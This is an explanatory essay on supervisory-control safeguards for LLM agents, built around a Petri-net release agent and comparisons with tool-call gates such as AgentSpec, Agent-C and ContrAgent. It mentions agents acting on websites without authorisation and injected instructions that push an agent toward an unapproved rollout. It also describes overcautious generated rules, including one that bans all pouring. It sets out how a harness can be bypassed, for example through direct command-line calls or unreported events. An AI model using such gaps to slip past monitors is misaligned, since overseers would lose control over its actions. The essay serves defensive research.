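|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rollout | 27 | 26 | 22 | no |
| With an abort step | 28 | 27 | 25 | no |
| With an abort step and an end to freezes | 30 | 28 | 28 | yes |
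| The same, with completion uncontrollable | 30 | 26 | 24 | no |
| The same, with a separate publish step | 32 | 30 | 30 | yes |

**One-step rollout.** A rollout starts, runs for a while, and goes live when it completes. Nothing ends a freeze. The supervisor can refuse everything except the incident, including the completion of a rollout. The program first deletes the state in which a release went live during a freeze. Two more states are stranded:

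- If a freeze catches a rollout halfway, the supervisor has to stop it from completing, and it stays halfway forever.
- If a freeze catches an approval that the agent hasn't used yet, the rollout can never start.

Once these two states are deleted, the corresponding states without a freeze have to be deleted too, because an incident could lead from them to the deleted states. None of the 22 remaining states has an unused approval, so the supervisor has to prevent the approval itself. The agent can still plan, test and ask for a review, but the reviewer can never approve.

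An abort step lets the agent discard a rollout interrupted by a freeze. The step adds one state, and the two states in which a rollout is under way no longer have to be removed. But a freeze still leaves the agent stuck if it has an unused approval, so the supervisor still refuses every approval.

Gu and Zhu then add an event, called a thaw, that ends a freeze. An approval held up by a freeze now only has to wait for the thaw. The program deletes only the two forbidden states (there are two because the freeze may end after the bad release), and the agent can deploy. If an incident occurs during a rollout, the supervisor keeps the rollout from completing until the freeze ends, unless the agent aborts the rollout first.

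In practice, no supervisor could do that. Once a rollout has started, the deployment infrastructure completes it without any further call from the agent that the supervisor could refuse. A supervisor built from this version would be correct for the model, but releases would still go live during freezes.

Gu and Zhu therefore class completion as uncontrollable, which they call the honest assignment. A rollout under way during a freeze is then exposed because it may complete at any moment, and one under way without a freeze is exposed because an incident may occur before it completes. As a result, the supervisor must prevent every rollout from starting. Approvals then have no use, so the program also deletes the two states that contain one, leaving 24 states. This failure does not depend on the nonblocking requirement, since even a supervisor that only had to be safe could never allow a rollout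 to start.

Changing the plant fixes this. In the last version, a completed rollout only stages the release, and a separate, controllable call publishes it. The program again deletes only the two forbidden states. The supervisor disables publishing during a freeze, so a staged release waits until the freeze ends. It disables no other step that the plant allows.

Real deployment systems offer something similar. Amazon Web Services' *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes "blue/green" deployment, in which a company keeps two identical production environments. Engineers install and test the new version in the idle one, then switch traffic to it. If that switch is a call that passes through the harness, it can serve as the publish step.

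### When tests and reviews are uncontrollable

The figures in the table are based on the generous assumption that the supervisor can refuse the outcome of a test or a review. A supervisor can keep the agent from requesting a review, but it can't stop the reviewer from approving once the agent has made the request. Gu and Zhu also examine what happens when these outcomes are uncontrollable.

Without the separate publish step, the deletions then go all the way back to the start:

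- An approval is stranded because no rollout may ever use it.
- A pending review is exposed because the reviewer may approve.
- A patch that has passed its tests is stranded because it can only go on to review.
- A patch awaiting its test result is exposed because it may pass.
- Every earlier state is stranded because it can only lead to that one.

Only the six terminal states remain, and the run doesn't start in any of them, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists. The problem comes from success, which leads to an approval that the agent can't use, whereas a failed test or a rejected review would end the run properly.

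A supervisor that refuses every rollout is still safe, but under it a run can get stuck holding an approval. A designer could remove the blocking by adding a controllable event that withdraws an unused approval and ends the run. The program would then return a supervisor, but the agent would still never release anything. As with the "hand over" event in the snapshot model, this easy way to finish would hide the real defect, which is that nobody can stop a rollout once it has started.

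The version with the publish step still works when tests and reviews are uncontrollable, because every state except the two forbidden ones can reach a terminal state.

However, it relies on freezes ending. The thaw is uncontrollable, so the supervisor can't bring it about, and during a freeze an agent with a staged release or an unused approval can only wait for it. If the designer classes the thaw as non-progressive, so that it no longer counts as a way to finish, both states are stranded and no supervisor exists. The designer could fix this by adding two controllable steps, one to discard a staged release during a freeze and one to withdraw an unused approval. Withdrawing an approval is harmless here because the agent can still deploy whenever there is no freeze.

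### From the net to the running system

So far, everything concerns the net. Gu and Zhu prove that if the supervisor is safe on the net, the running system stays safe too, provided that four conditions hold. They also show how the system can fail if any one of them doesn't:

- **The net's initial state must describe the real one.** If the net starts with an approval that no human gave, the agent can deploy without permission.
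- **The net must follow every step of the running system correctly.** If the interface mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy, the harness checks the wrong action.
- **Every unsafe situation must correspond to a forbidden state.** If the designer didn't forbid the states in which a password has leaked, the supervisor may allow the leak.
- **Nothing may bypass the harness.** If the agent can call the deployment service directly from a command line, the supervisor never gets to refuse the call.

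The proof is by induction. The net and the system match at the start, and each action or event keeps them matched. The supervisor keeps the net out of forbidden states, so the system never enters an unsafe one.

Gu and Zhu call the last condition complete mediation. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and requires a check every time a program accesses a protected object. Engineers can enforce it by running the agent in a sandbox and giving the credentials for its tools only to a trusted program. They can't assume that the condition holds, since Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes several cases of agents acting on outside websites without authorisation.

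Events must not bypass the harness either. If an incident freezes releases and nobody reports it, the harness may still let the agent publish. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, so each source of events has to report to the harness over an authenticated channel. When a report matches no currently possible transition, the harness stops admitting calls and alerts a human. This check doesn't catch a late report of a freeze, because an incident is possible at any time. By the time the report arrives, the agent may have published.

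Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness query the source of the freeze before it admits a release. An incident could still occur between the answer and the release. Their second condition closes this gap by requiring that an admitted action take effect together with the change in the net. In practice, the deployment service itself would probably have to check for a freeze at the moment it publishes.

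The theorem carries safety over from the net to the running system, but not nonblocking. Its four conditions require everything the running system does to have a counterpart in the net. For nonblocking to carry over, the running system would also have to be able to take the steps the net relies on to finish. For example, a rollout may hang forever because a server has failed. Completion is still possible in the net, so the state passes the test, and all four conditions can hold even though the real run is stuck.

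The harness can also cause blocking. The net's path to completion may require a call that the validator always rejects, because the supervisor is computed without taking the validator into account. Stopping after an unexpected event protects safety, but it may leave a half-finished job that only a human can resolve.

The difference between the model and the real system matters most for recovery. If the net contains a "restore" transition but the backup is empty, the supervisor may let the agent make a change that nobody can undo. A designer who wants to rely on the way back therefore has to test it on the real system as well as in the model.

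### Finishing a release and undoing it

A United Nations University report recommends that institutions make AI agents' state-changing actions interruptible, resumable and reversible. The nonblocking supervisor for the release agent doesn't make that agent's actions reversible. A live release counts as finished, and no transition leads from there to the previous version. The supervisor ensures that a run can always end, but it may end with a faulty release that nobody can withdraw.

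To guarantee more, the designer has to add a state in which the previous release is running again, and a controllable "roll back" event that leads to it from the live release. This event must also be available during a freeze, because an incident is a likely reason to use it.

The requirement then needs two colours, like those for an agent with several tasks. One colour marks all finished runs, including those that ended in a rollback. The other marks every state in which the previous release is serving customers, including all the states before publication. Gu and Zhu's terminal states can't express this second requirement, because a run has to be able to leave the early states to publish anything.

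The model also has to show when a rollback stops working. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* reports that the most common obstacle is a change in how programs store or exchange data. Suppose a new version compresses the data it saves. Once the new version has saved anything, the old one can't take over, because it can't read the compressed data. Like the expiry of the snapshot, this first save is an uncontrollable event in the model that leads from "live" to "live with no way back".

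If the previous release must remain reachable, the program deletes "live with no way back" and then "live". A staged release then cannot finish, so the deletions continue back to the start, as they did without a separate publish step. When tests and reviews are uncontrollable, no supervisor exists.

AWS avoids this problem by splitting such a change into two releases. The first can read both the old and the new format but still writes the old one. Once every server is running the first release, engineers deploy the second, which writes the new format. They can roll back from the second release to the first because the first can read everything the second has written. AWS calls this a two-phase deployment. It differs from Gu and Zhu's two-phase rollout, whose phases are installing a release and publishing it.

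The model must therefore keep reachable the state in which the first of the two releases is running. Once the second release has written data, the version before the first release is no longer reachable, which is why AWS usually waits a few days between the two. The model must also record whether every server has the first release, because a server without it could not read the new data.

Some obstacles to a rollback are hard to find by reading code. In another of AWS's examples, servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and a new version changes only that interval, to ten seconds. During the deployment, servers with the old version treat those with the new one as failed and close the connections. To catch such problems, AWS installs each new version on about half of a set of test servers, then on all of them, and then rolls it back. A designer could add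 this test to the release net, alongside the other tests and the security scan, and forbid publication unless the release has passed it.

Finally, the old version has to be kept somewhere. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes an arrangement in which the old environment keeps running for a set period after the switch, and a single action can send the traffic back to it. If a timer then shuts the old environment down, the model needs another uncontrollable event, and the supervisor again can't allow publication. If the shutdown instead requires a call that passes through the supervisor, the supervisor can refuse it until the owner has accepted the release. This means keeping a second production environment running until the owner decides.

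As with the snapshot, a rollback doesn't undo effects that the model leaves out, such as charges to customers.

### How much the evidence shows

The release agent comes from a single preprint, whose only experiment uses a script in place of a language model. The script proposes the correct next step, with two exceptions. An injected instruction sometimes makes it propose an immediate rollout, and 15 per cent of the time it proposes a legitimate step too early. Gu and Zhu varied the probability of an injection from 0 to 0.5 and ran 10,000 episodes at each setting.

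They compared the harness with a system that executes every proposal and with a classifier that misses 10 or 30 per cent of injected proposals. Even without injections, about 15 per cent of episodes ended in an unapproved deployment under each alternative, because the script sometimes started the rollout too early and the classifier checked only for attacks. No episode ended that way with the harness, and every task was completed. The harness refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature proposals per episode, in addition to the injected ones.

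The zero follows from the design, since a rollout can't start while the place "approved" is empty. The perfect completion rate depends on the script, which always continues after a refusal, as a language model may not. Every test and review in the script also succeeded, and no incident occurred. The experiment therefore tested whether the net refuses steps that are not yet enabled, but did not test the computed supervisor.

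Tests on real language models provide some evidence for the checks on calls. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested a Petri-net monitor with limited budgets on four models. With one of them, Qwen3-max, the monitor reduced the success rate of attacks on a standard benchmark from 21.2 per cent to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only two percentage points. But Li and colleagues don't compute a supervisor, so their results don't show whether the agent can always finish or go back.

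The net is also small, with 32 states that cover one patch, one reviewer and one release. If approvals carry digests, every digest needs its own copy of the place "approved", and Gu and Zhu warn that the number of states can grow exponentially. They leave larger nets, and harnesses that can't observe the whole state, to future work.

An engineer could easily have written the supervisor's only rule, "don't publish during a freeze", by hand for a net this small. The computation was more useful for testing the release process. It showed that with a one-step rollout, no supervisor can both allow deployments and keep releases from going live during a freeze.

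## How other safeguards for agents treat recovery

Gu and Zhu had to model the whole release process before computing a supervisor for it. Most safeguards for language-model agents work without such a model, comparing each proposed tool call with a set of rules. These safeguards differ in how much of the run they track, whether they allow for outcomes that nobody can block, and whether they keep a way back open.

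A useful test case is state A of the snapshot model, where the agent proposes to apply a change even though the snapshot may expire afterwards. If only the original state H is marked, a nonblocking supervisor does not allow the change, because H cannot be reached from C.

### Learning without getting stuck

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, ran into this problem early. An exploring robot has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, and it may be unable to reverse some of them. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) restricted exploration to plans that keep the probability of being able to return to the start above a level the user sets. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do a task and, at the same time, to get back to the start. When the estimated prospects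 of getting back fall too low, the robot stops the attempt and returns.

Both methods resemble nonblocking with the starting state marked, but they use probabilities instead of a yes-or-no answer. They also learn the way back, so the designer doesn't have to model it by hand. However, a learned estimate is least reliable where the robot has little experience, and a company can't let an agent delete production databases to learn which deletions are permanent.

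Shields are closer to supervisors. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety formula and a simplified model of the environment. The shield blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation, including a violation that the environment would cause. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Ray places today's tool-call gates in the same lineage.

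Suppose the safety formula is "never apply a change without a snapshot". At state A, the shield allows the change because a snapshot exists. If the snapshot then expires, the system is trapped at C, although nothing has violated the formula.

If the designer added C to the forbidden states, the shield would refuse the change too, because it takes the expiry into account. But the designer would have to know about the trap in advance, whereas a program that computes a nonblocking supervisor finds it. C is easy to spot in a model with four states, but the deadlock in the cat-and-mouse maze is less obvious, and it breaks no safety rule either.

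Later work extended shields to environments that behave randomly, and some shields interfere as little as possible. Neither feature requires a shield to keep a way back open, so the designer still has to specify that requirement.

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012) studied maximal permissiveness for agents whose programs people write by hand in ConGolog, a logic-based language that lets a program leave some choices open. As Gu and Zhu note, this work characterised maximally permissive supervisors for agent programs with uncontrollable actions. A designer can describe the agent and the requirement as programs instead of listing states. A language model has no such program to analyse, so its supervisor has to rely on a model of the tools.

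### Rules about the next call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule is triggered when an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. The software can also respond by stopping the agent, having the language model re-examine its plan, or carrying out an action chosen in advance.

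A condition can refer to the run so far only if someone writes code to examine it. The system doesn't compute what might happen after the call, so at state A, a rule that checks for a snapshot would find one and allow the change.

The advantage is that a user can add one rule for one known danger without describing the rest of the system. The predefined actions can also do more than a basic supervisor, which only refuses events. For example, if the snapshot still exists, a rule could restore the database when a test fails, without waiting for the agent to propose it.

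### What a gate can enforce

Ray asks which policies a software gate can enforce if it must decide whether to allow each irreversible call before it happens. The gate should prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the policy. Ray proves that such a gate exists only for safety policies, meaning those where every violation becomes definite at some finite point. The gate's memory must also be able to distinguish permitted histories from others.

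The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't reverse the payment. If the gate refuses the payment, it may block an agent that would have confirmed it. A program that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would avoid both problems, but a gate in front of an irreversible tool can't do this.

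"Every change is eventually reversed" fails for the same reason. But "never enter a state from which H cannot be reached" is a safety policy, because the system breaks it at a definite step. A gate can enforce it if it has a list of these states and of the earlier calls that could let an uncontrollable event lead to them. Computing a nonblocking supervisor provides this information.

In Ray's theorem, a refusal is an event with no outside effect, so refusing is always safe. But refusing can prevent recovery, as in the three-state machine, where refusing the repair left the machine broken.

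Ray's gates handle data more easily than a finite model does. They can cap daily transfers to each of any number of recipients by keeping a separate counter for each one. However, a program can analyse such a policy in advance only if the counters are restricted. If policies can use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero, no algorithm can determine for every such policy whether it ever forbids anything.

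### Checking that a run can still end properly

Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to checking for a way to finish. It records every tool call and its result. Its rules can require that one call come before another, such as identifying a customer before opening an order, or that one call follow another, such as closing a file after opening it.

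When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas, whether some continuation would end the run in accordance with the rules. It allows the call only if one exists. If K is the set of complete runs that obey the rules, this means allowing σ after a history w when

wσ ∈ K̄

where K̄ again contains all the initial parts of the runs in K. This is how the nonblocking supervisor in the proof of Ramadge and Wonham's Proposition 4.1 treats controllable events.

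But that supervisor also needs K to be controllable, so that no uncontrollable event can take the plant outside K̄. Agent-C can't check this because it has no plant model. Its solver looks for any continuation that satisfies the formulas, so the one it finds may depend on later calls returning favourable results.

Suppose a rule requires a restore call after every change. At state A, Agent-C allows the change because a restore call could come later. If the snapshot expires first, the agent can still make the call and receive an error. The failed call satisfies the rule, because rules of this kind can't refer to the results of later calls.

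The designer can add a rule that a restore call needs an existing snapshot, and Agent-C can check for one in the live system. If the snapshot expires, the agent can neither restore the database nor end the run properly. If it tries to end the run, Agent-C records an error because an obligation is still open, but the database stays as it is. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process modifies the tools' state, and a provider's expiry timer would violate that assumption.

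Reading the live system still has an advantage over relying on a model of it, which may be out of date. When Agent-C refuses a call from an open-weight language model, it can also discard the call's text and generate another call from that point. In the retail test with Qwen3-8B, doing this instead of prompting the model again reduced the rejected output from 257 to 18 tokens (short pieces of text) per use of the agent.

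### Contracts with the environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each requirement into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. Its system, ContrAgent, follows the history of calls and results and blocks an event once it finds that no continuation can satisfy the assumption or the guarantee.

In the snapshot example, the assumption could be that the snapshot doesn't expire, and the guarantee could be that the agent eventually restores every change. Both can still hold at state A, so ContrAgent allows the change. If a tool later reports that the snapshot has expired, ContrAgent can attribute the failure to the environment instead of the agent. This helps an investigator but doesn't bring back the snapshot. ContrAgent can also withhold the tool's report from the agent, but Xiao and colleagues point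 out that suppressing a result doesn't undo what the tool did.

When a contract requires a specific next action, ContrAgent tells the agent what to do and refuses everything else. If an obligation has no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent does nothing. In both cases the agent still has to take the required action itself.

The method for detecting hopeless runs simplifies the remaining formula after each event and reports a violation when the formula reduces to "false". The check stays fast because the time it takes doesn't grow with the length of the run. However, a formula may become impossible to satisfy before it reduces to "false", so the agent may take further steps in a run that can no longer comply.

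Xiao and colleagues also check a library of contracts for conflicts by testing whether all the assumptions and guarantees can hold at once. This check is weaker than the nonconflicting condition for supervisors. In the earlier example, the records team forbade discarding a snapshot and the operations team forbade every change. The check passes because a run in which the agent never takes a snapshot satisfies both policies, even though an agent that does take one gets stuck.

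Two related systems also check histories. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into a single solver query about the whole run. *Tether* (2026) addresses mistakes in the policy itself. A language model tries either to prove that the policy always preserves a stated safety property or to find a counterexample, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. The policy in *Tether*'s experiments had 24 rules. A policy that refused every call could pass such a test and still leave the agent stuck.

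Some safeguards estimate future risk. ProbGuard, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, learns a model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. This avoids building a model by hand, but estimating risk doesn't establish that a way back exists.

### What the experiments measured

The tests differ too much for a ranking, but each compares an agent with and without the safeguard:

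| Method and test | Safety result, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot tasks | hazardous tasks carried out: up to 79% → 0%, depending on category | 59% → 54% of safe tasks | about 1 ms to evaluate a rule's conditions |
| Agent-C, retail service with Qwen3-32B | runs that obeyed the policy: 38% → 100% | 26% → 53%, counting only runs that obeyed the policy | 333 → 480 seconds per task, averaged over retail and airline tests |
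| ContrAgent, seven service domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash | forbidden tasks blocked: 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% of permitted tasks | 0.135 seconds more per task |
| Ray's stricter gate, attacks on a local agent | successful attacks: 4.7% → 0.4% | 25% → 18% | gate blocked 78% of calls |

AgentSpec's results on program code show how much its protection depends on its rules. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the 25 risk categories, the programs did not contain the flaw the request had asked for. In the other 23, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result is weak evidence of how well AgentSpec would catch dangers nobody has described.

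When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 per cent of the risky code in the test cases. One generated rule for the robot banned all pouring, which prevented the robot from watering a houseplant.

Agent-C's perfect compliance largely follows from its design, because it enforces the same policy that the test checks. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, though some of it comes from counting only compliant runs as successes. Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec on the same tasks, with rules they wrote themselves. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed more retail tasks than AgentSpec (53 per cent against 37) but slightly fewer airline tasks (36 per cent against 39).

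ContrAgent had the smallest effect on useful work. Putting the same procedures in the agent's prompt blocked 94 per cent of forbidden tasks but reduced success on permitted ones to 64 per cent. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent, while ContrAgent still blocked 98. In healthcare, ContrAgent's success rate fell from 90 to 83 per cent because the agent gave up after a refusal when it could have tried again, and a nonblocking supervisor would not prevent that either.

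Xiao and colleagues tested defences against hidden instructions by replaying recorded runs up to the first blocked call. The share of successful attacks on GPT-4o fell from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds. But a replay can't show what the agent would have done after the call was blocked.

Blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, so a safeguard has to be tested with the agent still running. In Ray's experiments, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was in place. In 389 pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 only with it. For a more lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22, which is not a statistically significant difference.

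None of these measures shows whether someone could have restored the system after a mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) comes closer by examining cases in which an agent silently corrupts data and can then no longer complete its task. In those cases, blocking the wrong call prevented the violation and increased the number of tasks completed. A direct test of recovery would stop agents at arbitrary points and try to return the system to a chosen state.

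### Undoing an action after it has happened

"Rolling back" an agent's step can mean different things in different systems. Agent-C backtracks by discarding text that the model has generated but no tool has executed. ContrAgent rolls back a refused call by removing the call from its own record. Neither operation reverses an effect on the outside world, because the call never ran.

Restoring a snapshot or returning traffic to the previous release reverses an effect. Undoing a change has an important advantage over refusing it, because nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance. An agent can make a change that looks reasonable, and a person can reverse it the next day when customers complain. A safeguard that refuses calls has to identify the danger before the call runs, and it sometimes blocks harmless work.

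But undo works only for effects that the system can reverse, and only while the means of reversing them exist. Undo and supervision therefore work best together. A supervisor's model can include undo as an event such as "restore", and the supervisor can refuse calls that would make that event unavailable. For example, an agent may change a database freely while a protected copy exists, but it may not delete the copy.
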